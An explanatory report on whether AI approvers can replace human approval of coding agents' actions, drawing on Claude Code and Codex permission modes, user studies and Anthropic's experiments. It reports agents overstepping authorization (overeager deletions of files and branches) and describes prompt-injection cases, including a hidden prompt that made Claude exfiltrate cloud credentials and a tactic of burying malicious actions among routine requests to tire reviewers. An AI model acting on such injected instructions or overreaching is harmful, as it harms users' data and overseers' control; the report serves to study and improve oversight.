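# Human approval of AI agents, and whether AI approvers can replace it

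## What it means to approve an AI agent's actions

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or a payment service. In *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs something from a person. Some of these actions delete files, move money or send messages, so the usual safeguard is for the agent to stop before a risky step and wait for a person to approve it.

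During 2026 the makers of the main coding agents began to hand that approval to other AI models. On three of Anthropic's subscription plans, its coding agent Claude Code now starts in a mode in which a second model, rather than the user, reviews actions, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. OpenAI's coding agent Codex still sends its requests to the user by default, but OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a setting that sends them to a reviewing agent. An AI approver is a model that allows or blocks another agent's tool calls. A tool call is one action that an agent proposes, such as a command, a file deletion or a payment. Products call the approver a classifier, a reviewer or a permission checker. Whether it can replace the person depends on what the person was contributing.

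### One task, from request to decision

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear old files out of a project folder. The agent lists the contents, finds several hundred files whose names end in .tmp, and proposes the command `find . -name '*.tmp' -delete`. This tool call would delete every file with that ending in the folder and its subfolders, without moving them to the trash first.

In Claude Code's Manual mode, a `find` command that only lists files runs without a prompt, because Anthropic treats plain searches as read-only. Adding `-delete` triggers a permission prompt, which stops the agent until a person allows or refuses that one tool call. Anthropic's sample prompt shows a short description, the command and up to four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to automatic review; no. If a `find` deletion contains an asterisk, no saved permission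 rule can replace the user's answer, so the prompt appears every time.

The user asked the agent to delete *old* files, but the command doesn't check a file's age, so it would also delete one written a minute ago. The command falls partly outside the scope of authorization, which is the set of actions and targets the user has permitted. It is an overeager action, a step the agent takes to help with the task but that exceeds what the user permitted. The same command could have a worse cause, prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent reads in order to redirect it. For example, a text file in the folder might have contained planted instructions to delete things, which the agent followed. The approval prompt might look identical in both cases.

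An attentive user refuses and types a comment, say "only files older than thirty days", which Claude Code passes to the agent as the reason for the refusal, and the agent tries again. An inattentive user presses Enter to approve the command, while other users may read it carefully and still not know what it does. Anthropic concedes this in *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), which uses a nearly identical command as its example of something a non-technical office worker should not have to judge.

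Codex might never ask the user to approve the deletion. OpenAI separates the approval policy, which determines when the agent must ask, from the sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. With the preset that OpenAI recommends for version-controlled folders, Codex can run commands freely inside the working folder but needs approval to edit files outside it or reach the network. The deletion only affects files inside the folder, so it runs without approval. A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do, which for many tasks is more useful than an approval request, but it doesn't help here because everything the user could lose is in the folder that the agent is free to change.

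### The levels at which a person can direct an agent

Approving each action gives users the most detailed control, but it is also the most tiring approach. Anthropic observes that repeated prompts create friction and that users sometimes stop paying attention to them. This decline in attention, called approval fatigue, leads people to approve repeated requests without reading them.

A person can instead approve a plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the folder and writes out what it intends to do, and the software ordinarily blocks edits until the user accepts. For the cleanup, the plan might read "remove temporary files older than thirty days", which a non-programmer can judge. But the user has approved only that sentence, and the agent still has to translate it into a command. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which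 experienced developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it would do. This shortcut fails when the agent translates the plan into the wrong command.

With standing rules, people decide even earlier. A Claude Code user can write rules that allow certain commands, forbid them or require approval for them, and the software checks the prohibitions first. The rules match a command's text, not its effect, so a rule against commands beginning with `rm`, the ordinary deletion command, does not stop `find` with `-delete`, which also deletes files. People also find it hard to foresee what they will want to refuse. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) randomly assigned participants either to write such policies or to approve actions one at a time. In an analysis of 94 early participants, the share of overreach blocked was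 25 percentage points lower among policy writers than among people approving each action. There were only 16 policy writers, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 points to 40, so it is clearer that they blocked less than how much less. Over the whole study, people approving each action still allowed 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they were asked about.

A rule also needs something to enforce it. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026), a study of the instruction files that users install in agents, distinguishes checkpoints that the surrounding software enforces from those that exist only as instructions. If a user types "Check with me before deleting anything" into the conversation, that checkpoint may exist only as an instruction, and a later instruction file can undo it.

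The remaining levels apply after the agent has started. A user can watch the agent and interrupt it. Anthropic's usage data indicate that experienced Claude Code users tend to work this way, auto-approving about twice as often as new users but also interrupting more often. This suits a long job that goes wrong gradually, but it does little to prevent a deletion that finishes in under a second. Alternatively, the user can review the result, as programmers do when they let an agent edit freely and then read through the changes. That works if the changes can be undone. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that reversibility is a property of the action itself, whoever authorized it. An edit to a file under version control is easy to reverse. The temporary files were probably never under version control, so their deletion could not be undone, however carefully someone had approved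 it.

In a report on managing the risks of agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) assume that people cannot approve every step of a long chain of actions. They recommend mixing levels of human oversight according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing approval requirements only as an agent proves reliable.

### In the loop and on the loop

Most of these arrangements put a human either "in the loop", where an action waits for a person's decision, or "on the loop", where the system acts unless a person watching it intervenes. A permission prompt puts the user in the loop. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a user on the loop, in which the user is notified of a medium-risk action and has perhaps thirty seconds to cancel it before it becomes final.

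The vocabulary is familiar from the debate over weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into those that use force only on a human command, those that a human operator can override, and those that need no human. It counted a weapon of the second kind, with a human "on the loop", as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to matter. The report quoted a US Army lawyer, a proponent of such weapons, who wrote that oversight by an operator who was "merely a rubber stamp" would not be effective.

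Mitchell and colleagues find that the phrase "human in the loop" combines three traditions. In the supervision of automated aircraft and industrial plants, the human prevents unintended harm. In autonomous weapons, the human authorizes consequential acts. In machine learning, the human's responses serve as feedback for training. A user who answers a permission prompt may be doing all three jobs at once, and can do one well and another badly. If a tired user approves everything, and a developer then trains on those approvals as signs of success, the next model learns from feedback that doesn't distinguish good actions from bad ones.

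### Bainbridge's ironies and automation bias

Supervising a machine that usually works was difficult long before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can enlarge the problems with human operators that it was supposed to remove. The designer regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, plus the job of monitoring the automated ones.

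Monitoring an automated process erodes the abilities the job requires. Skills decay without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may now be an inexperienced one, and has to take over when something has gone wrong and more skill than usual is needed. Operators also lose their knowledge of the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Attention is a worse problem. Citing vigilance experiments, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which very little happens. And if the computer is there because it decides better or faster than people do, the person asked to check its decisions has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

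Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper takes much of its evidence on agents from users' own reports or from neighbouring activities such as essay writing. The argument also fits agents imperfectly because Bainbridge's operator watches a quiet panel, whereas permission prompts interrupt the user repeatedly, mostly over harmless actions. The point about decaying skill carries over more easily, since someone who has let an agent write all their shell commands for a year is less likely to notice a missing age test.

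Bainbridge suggested an automatic alarm to compensate for lapses in human vigilance, but she recognized that someone would then have to notice if the alarm stopped working. An AI approver presents much the same problem, since someone has to notice if it fails.

Automation bias is a related but distinct weakness in which people rely on a machine's output instead of checking for themselves. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, reproduces a definition by Mosier and colleagues that divides the resulting mistakes into omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, where a person follows a wrong recommendation. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When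 the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that correct computer alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect alerts raised them by 86.6%.

Those participants were taking advice from a tool that was presented as competent. In a permission prompt, the agent asks to do something it has proposed, and people may well be warier of that. The situations are more alike when an AI approver screens the requests. A user who knows that something else is checking has a reason to stop checking, and is then prone to an omission error whenever the approver fails to flag a danger.

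### Counting an approver's mistakes

An approver can make two kinds of error. The miss rate, which some sources call the false-negative rate, is the share of unacceptable actions that the approver allows. The false-block rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of acceptable actions that the approver refuses. The two rates have different denominators, which matters a good deal when dangerous actions are rare.

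Take an invented case in which an agent makes 1,000 requests and 5 of them are dangerous. Four imaginary approvers handle them as follows.

| Approver | Requests approved | Miss rate | False-block rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allows everything | 1,000 | 100% (5 of 5) | 0% | 99.5% |
| Refuses 70, including all 5 dangers | 930 | 0% | 6.5% (65 of 995) | 93.5% |
| Refuses 70, all of them harmless | 930 | 100% (5 of 5) | 7.0% (70 of 995) | 92.5% |
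| Refuses 14, including 4 dangers | 986 | 20% (1 of 5) | 1.0% (10 of 995) | 98.9% |

Overall accuracy is close to useless for judging these approvers. The one who allows everything is right 99.5% of the time but misses every danger, and it still scores higher than the one in the last row, which catches four dangers out of five. The approval rate alone is also close to useless, because the two middle approvers both allow 93% of requests, yet one stops every danger and the other stops none. Anthropic has reported that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, but that figure alone doesn't show whether they reviewed the prompts carefully.

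Real measurements are harder than this. Someone has to decide which requests were dangerous, and that depends on what the particular user had permitted. With only 5 dangerous cases, each one changes the miss rate by 20 percentage points, so a reliable estimate needs either many requests or a test set deliberately stocked with dangerous ones. A miss can destroy something permanently, while a false block may only waste a minute, though enough false blocks will persuade people to switch the approver off.

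Adding a second approver may help less than expected. If two approvers each miss 20% of dangers independently, only 4% of dangers will get past both. But if they share a model or a source of evidence, they may miss the same dangers (correlated failure), and at worst 20% will still get past both.

### Catching harm and having standing

Error rates measure how reliably an approver catches harm, but not whether its approval has standing, meaning that it comes from someone who is entitled to give permission and can answer for it afterwards. The aviation tradition is mostly about reliability, and the weapons tradition is mostly about standing. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling agents inside companies, makes the same distinction between an agent's ability to start an operation and the organization's authority to approve it.

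A person can have the authority to approve an action without being an effective safeguard, and an effective safeguard can lack that authority. In an internal security exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee by email into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. The prompt hid an instruction to read the machine's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address among routine setup steps. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The employee was a legitimate user with the authority to give instructions, but their involvement provided no protection. Anthropic notes that its model-level defences rely on the user's intent, so a classifier had nothing anomalous to catch. Conversely, if a company required its finance director to sign off on large payments, and a model could detect fraudulent ones better than the director, the model's verdict would be better evidence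 about a payment but wouldn't satisfy the requirement for the director's approval.

A user can accept responsibility for actions that nobody reviews. Claude Code, for example, has a mode that skips nearly all permission checks, and on first use it shows the user a prompt to accept responsibility for what the agent does without them. An AI approver does review the agent's actions, but it isn't clear that it can be held accountable for them. Human Rights Watch raised the same worry about autonomous weapons. It considered whether the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the robot itself could be held responsible when such a weapon acts unlawfully, and found none of these options satisfactory.

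Better accuracy might not remove the worry. Bainbridge expected people to remain involved in automated systems partly because "the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component". This is a claim about public acceptance, and it holds even where the human component adds little safety. Certification is a possible way around the problem. A named body states that an agent meets a stated standard, and others may rely on that statement. The certifier is then answerable for the statement, but it vouches only for the agent in general, and the user with the project folder still needs someone to decide whether to allow this deletion.

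## How people answer permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code's users approve almost every permission request they see. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share at 93%, and in August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put it at 97%. Growing carelessness would explain the increase, but so would two other changes. Auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place, became available in March, and the people who kept answering prompts themselves may differ from those who stopped. The agents also improved, giving people fewer reasons to refuse.

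Anthropic concedes that most permission prompts in Claude Code probably concern safe, routine commands that even attentive users would approve. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, and Anthropic infers that they scrutinize plans more. The 39% doesn't measure how well people catch harm, because someone may reject a harmless plan just to get a smaller change or a different software library. But it is evidence that users don't accept everything Claude Code shows them.

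### The prompts people switch off

The approval rate covers only the prompts that still appear, and users have removed a great many. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python or Node, which is nearly as broad because an interpreter will run any program the agent writes. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. If they are percentages of all active users, nearly half let the agent run almost any command without a prompt; otherwise, about a quarter do.

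Some users skip the prompts altogether. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. Users approve 97% of the remaining prompts, even though one might expect those to be less routine and refused more often.

### What users say about reading requests

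For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The researchers consider this an underestimate because it is self-reported. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds, which "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

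Skimming can be sensible if people skim the right requests. In the same survey, 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same of requests they didn't expect. Some interviewees paid less attention inside a sandbox, which they relied on to limit any damage. A user who chose well which requests to check closely could approve 97% of requests without being negligent.

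The evidence that people triage prompts well is weaker. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, 79% of whom used Claude Code, about seven types of agent action. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for reaching the internet or connected services, at 36%. Destructive commands fell in between, so at least a fifth of the developers often approved, without close review, requests that triage is supposed to catch.

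Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to often approve without close review (70%) than those who reported none (43%). Wu and colleagues suspected that heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more, but the association remained after adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample was not representative, and the researchers treat all of these associations as exploratory, but the data give little reason to think that permission prompts fail only with careless people.

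Developers who made a habit of inspecting diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other sensitive types without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

### Neglect or a change of method

Users who stop reading permission prompts may have stopped supervising the agent, or they may be supervising it in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the main evidence for the second possibility. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure exceeded 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions (a turn runs from when the agent starts working to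 when it stops).

Anthropic interprets this as a shift in strategy. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that it matters more whether a person is in a position to intervene.

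The same figures have other possible explanations, some of which Anthropic lists itself. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input however people supervise them. Claude Code's settings at the time required approval by default, so new users began with that method whether or not they preferred it. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the February publication averaged about five a day. Such users may have supervised differently from the start. Part of the rise in interruptions could also come from users turning off the prompts, since they can no longer correct the agent by refusing one and may interrupt it instead.

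People who watch an agent stop some dangerous actions, but they mostly intervene to steer it. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Other people interrupted because they had received enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). Claude classified the interruptions, and this list of reasons is not exhaustive. Preventing harm is not a separate category, though some corrections may have averted serious damage. The results were similar in a survey of developers by Wu and colleagues, where 57% watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 34% intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive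 command.

Wu and colleagues did not find that users who grant the most autonomy compensate by looking harder at the remaining requests or adding protections, as would be expected if they had exchanged one safeguard for another. The study paired the autonomy that developers granted in each of 11 activities, such as testing or planning, with each of the seven action types. In 48 of the 77 pairs, more autonomy was associated with more frequent approval without close review. More autonomy was not reliably associated with greater use of safeguards in any of 110 comparisons.

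People watching an agent can also miss faults that produce no visible error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed short Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes delivered faulty code. Participants readily identified faults that made the visible checks fail, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent faults, where the code was wrong but passed the checks. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Skill in Python improved the odds of catching a silent fault, but experience with AI agents did not. A visible failure seemed to sharpen attention only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These last numbers are small, and the experiment concerned finished code rather than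 permission prompts, but it suggests that someone who plans to interrupt "when something goes wrong" will often need a visible sign of the failure.

Experienced users have probably changed how they supervise the agent, giving up a check on individual commands before they run. How much they lose depends on how good that check was.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tried to measure that in an experiment it published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the experiment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved. Anthropic then compared the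 testers' answers with auto mode's verdicts on the same commands.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and that the testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
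|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company had used both approvers and let either one stop a command, they would have stopped 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6%. On these figures, a human check adds almost nothing to the model, raising detection by 0.6 percentage points, compared with 76 for adding the model to a human check.

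The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed (6 of 116). If their successes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. People and auto mode tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because these looked less alarming to both. Hopes for a human backstop usually rest on people and machines missing different commands, and these results show no sign of that.

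How the two checks are combined also matters. If a company sent every command the model blocked to the tester for a final decision, and the testers answered as they had before, only the 137 commands that both the model and the tester refused would stay blocked. The real number would surely be higher, because a person who knew the model had blocked a command would look at it again. But auto mode does sometimes ask the user to approve a blocked action, and the experiment provides no evidence on how people answer then.

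Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits the approval fatigue that Anthropic had already reported among its users, but fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Anthropic doesn't say that it chose the moment of the swap at random, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers to begin with. Fatigue also can't explain why testers approved about five in six dangerous commands when they had hardly begun.

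### How far the experiment reaches

The testers were paid to work in a disposable environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so they had less reason to read the prompts than a developer whose unsaved work or customer database is at stake. Several participants in the study by Salerno and colleagues said they take more care at work or outside a controlled setting. Paid participants can also be inattentive for reasons that have little to do with permission prompts. Wu and colleagues discarded 251 of the 583 submissions to their survey because people had finished implausibly fast. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which ought to have made them more careful. The true figure for developers on real projects could well be higher than 13.6%, but it would have to be several times higher to come close to the model's.

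The experiment also tested only one kind of danger, a command that is harmful on its face. In many important cases, the harm depends on what the user wants. Deleting a branch is routine if the user asked for it and a disaster if the user meant a different one, and only someone who knows what the user wanted can tell. The experiment could not show the user's advantage in such cases, because a stranger's planted command tests whether people recognize danger, not whether they know their own intentions. Anthropic's earlier tests also suggest that users have this advantage. Auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, and the company had collected those examples partly from sessions in which an employee said no. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure. The August experiment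 does not contradict this, because it measured how people ordinarily respond to prompts, not how well a careful reviewer can do.

The test also counted only one kind of error, allowing a dangerous command, so an approver that refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic has measured how often its classifier blocks harmless actions, but on other data, and it gives no corresponding figure for the testers. It also doesn't say how many different dangerous commands the test used. If there were only a few, the model's 116 misses might come from one or two commands that it allowed repeatedly, and the 89% would be weak evidence of how it handles dangerous commands in general.

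Finally, the company that sells the AI approver commissioned the study and published it to explain why it was making that approver the default. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and even a study design that considerably favoured the approver would not explain all of a 75-percentage-point gap. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely, but noted that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claim to have largely stopped prompt injection. He worried about a planted instruction to run a malicious package that looks like an ordinary download tool. Neither a person nor a model could recognize that danger from the command alone.

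### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions, which avoids the artificial setting. The sessions were from May and June 2026, had been flagged for review by Anthropic's safety systems, and came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured how severe the harm was, with 0 for a reversible change to a scratch file, 7 for something like deleting rows from a live database, and 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. The other measured how explicitly the user had requested the action. Harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

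The difference is in the direction we would expect from the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and at the time they had to turn auto mode on. Those who did may have been more skilled or had better backups and tidier projects. Their tasks probably differed too. Anthropic advises users to review actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will contain more work where a severe accident is possible, and will look worse even if people and the model are equally good at stopping accidents.

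The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on how many sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, exactly 25 of them seriously harmful. If the systems flagged 400 manual sessions and 1,040 automatic ones, including every harmful session, the rates would be about 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. There is no particular reason to think this happened, but the published figures don't rule it out.

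People in manual sessions also don't see every command. About half of command-line users have rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules while it runs. Some of the harm in the manual sessions may therefore have come from commands that nobody saw. This hardly matters to a company choosing between the modes, because it wants to know how each works in practice, including these rules. But the comparison is much weaker evidence about human judgement than the experiment is.

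### Prompts that reveal too little

Fresh testers may approve most dangerous commands partly because of what the prompt shows them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, in which coding agents misused their access to files or could have. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent run without prompts.) Of these reports, 97 concerned Claude Code and 61 Codex. The paper sorts the causes into failures by the model, by the surrounding software and in the user's review, and some reports fall under more than one.

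The user's review contributed to 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the user's files. Six reports involved both. One prompt asked for permission to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks like an ordinary installation step, but approving it lets any code in the script run. Another user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a chain of shell commands that checked for the file, edited it and searched it again, and included an option to stop asking about that editing command in future.

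In the `setup.py` case, reading the prompt carefully doesn't help, because the information isn't on the screen. The user would have to open the codebase in another window and read it. People who find that they rarely learn anything from the prompts will sensibly read them less, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive and uninformative prompts drive users to approve everything. This explains the bypass statistics at least as well as laziness does.

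The reports can't show how common any of this is. People rarely post about a prompt they refused in time, as they do about an agent that wiped their drive, so the collection almost inevitably leaves out the successes of human review. Among the reports it does include, review by the user was the least frequent of the three causes. The model contributed in 168 of the 290 reports and the surrounding software in 218.

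People seem to do better when a request describes consequences in ordinary language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, the 34 participants who judged actions one at a time had no software background, but they blocked 59.6% of the overreach, more than four times the rate among Anthropic's testers. Plain wording may be part of the reason, and redesigned requests could build on it, but the two experiments differ in almost every other way. Seven of the 18 requests overreached, which gave participants good reason to stay alert, whereas Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous prompt in a whole session. The results also varied greatly with the action. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent phone an airport without having been asked to, but only 7 let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

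### When more requests make things worse

If attention runs down with use, then each harmless request uses up some of what the dangerous one will need. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, builds a model of this. A piece of software called a guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold run at once, and the guard sends the rest to a human reviewer. Lowering the threshold sends more actions to the person. The reviewer catches every danger at first but tires after a certain number of reviews, C. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching a danger is

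r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

With a capacity of C = 25, the reviewer catches every danger in the first 25 requests. The catch rate then falls to 60% by the 45th request and is 20% from the 65th onwards.

Dangerous actions can get through if the guard sends the reviewer too few requests, because some then run unreviewed, or too many, because the reviewer is exhausted by the time many of the dangerous ones arrive. Turan ran the model on 125 agent actions, scored for risk by simple rules and a language model, to find what share of requests the guard should send to the reviewer to let the fewest dangerous actions through.

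| Capacity C | Safest share to send to the reviewer | Dangers let through at that share | Dangers let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, asking about every action was less safe than asking about roughly two-thirds of them. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by burying one malicious action among many routine ones. With a reviewer capacity of 25 and a guard that sent the reviewer 88% of routine actions, adding 50 routine actions gave the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. With a guard that sent only 26%, that chance stayed at zero until the attacker added about 100 routine actions, after which the reviewer tired here too.

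Turan says plainly that this is a simulation. No person reviewed anything in it, and the main result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in the way the formula describes. One author labelled the 125 actions and weighted the set towards hard cases, and 83 of them count as dangerous. In ordinary work almost every request is harmless, which would strengthen the case for sending fewer of them to the reviewer, provided the guard can tell which ones to send. On Turan's hard cases it mostly couldn't, and to avoid missing any dangerous action it had to send practically every safe one as well.

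The assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect fits the other evidence least well. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous requests at first, and later only about 5%. If those figures carried over to real work, sparing people from routine prompts would at best bring the rate back to 17%, and most dangerous requests would still get through. Reducing the number of requests is a good remedy for fatigue, but it doesn't help a reviewer who never read the requests or couldn't interpret them.

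One human experiment comes close to testing whether people block more out-of-bounds actions when they see fewer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a model screened the 18 actions for a second group and forwarded only ten, including all seven that were out of bounds. The 44 people in this group blocked 53.9% of the seven, slightly less than the 59.6% among those who saw every request. Fewer prompts brought no visible improvement, but 18 requests in an eleven-minute session are probably too few to tire anyone. Turan says the next step is a study that measures how real reviewers tire.

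## Claude Code's auto mode: a classifier in the approver's place

Auto mode's classifier decides most of the approval requests that Claude Code would otherwise put to the user. Suppose a programmer asks the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a project. Some exist only on the programmer's machine, while others are on a shared server where colleagues may be using them. The agent lists the branches on the server and proposes a command to delete those that match a pattern. Anthropic adapted this example from its internal log of incidents in which its agents did more than the user intended.

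### From tool call to verdict

Many of the agent's actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code first checks each action against the user's rules, which may allow it, forbid it or require a prompt. It then allows most read-only actions, such as listing branches, and most edits to files inside the project folder. Programmers can review those edits later through version control. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including web requests, edits outside the project and shell commands that change something.

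The user's rules apply before the classifier, so they can let a dangerous command through. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow any program to run, but narrower ones stay in force. If the programmer had once allowed every command beginning with `git push`, the deletion would run without review, because a form of that command deletes a branch on a server. Anthropic warns that narrow rules can let a destructive argument through, and offers a setting that sends such commands to the classifier as well. The setting is off by default, and turning it on makes each of those commands wait for the classifier's decision.

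Without such a rule, the deletion reaches the classifier, which works in two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-word verdict with no reasoning, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the command, the command runs. If it flags the command, the model gets the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides. Anthropic reserves written reasoning for flagged actions because it takes time and money.

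The classifier is instructed to judge a command by what it does, regardless of how it looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should evaluate the script's contents. If the agent joins several commands together, the classifier should treat them as one action.

### What the classifier doesn't read

In the March 2026 design, the classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removed the agent's explanations and everything its tools returned.

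Anthropic left out the agent's explanations so that they could not sway the classifier into a bad decision. An agent that has misread a request tends to justify its action with the same misreading, for instance by writing that the user implicitly approved it. Anthropic left out tool outputs because prompt injection usually arrives through them, and instructions on a web page can't influence the classifier if it never reads the page. In Anthropic's example, a file contains an instruction to send the project's secret keys to an outside address. The classifier doesn't see the file, but it does see the agent's attempt to send the keys, and it can block the attempt because the user never requested it.

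Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. When it received the agent's text and the tool outputs as well, it did worse on overeager actions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The user's messages therefore prevent many false blocks, but they also lead the classifier to approve some actions it would otherwise have blocked.

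Without tool outputs, the classifier lacks information about where things came from. If the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up. In the branch example, the user asked the agent to delete only *old* branches, but the classifier can't see when anyone last worked on a branch. It also can't see inside a script that was already in the project, so a command like `python3 setup.py` may be no more informative to the classifier than to a person.

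How much tool outputs help an approver seems to depend on how clear the user's instructions are. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that adding tool outputs reduced misses only when the request also stated which objects the agent could change. Tool outputs may show that a branch belongs to a colleague, for example, but the approver still can't decide correctly if nobody has said whether the agent may change colleagues' branches.

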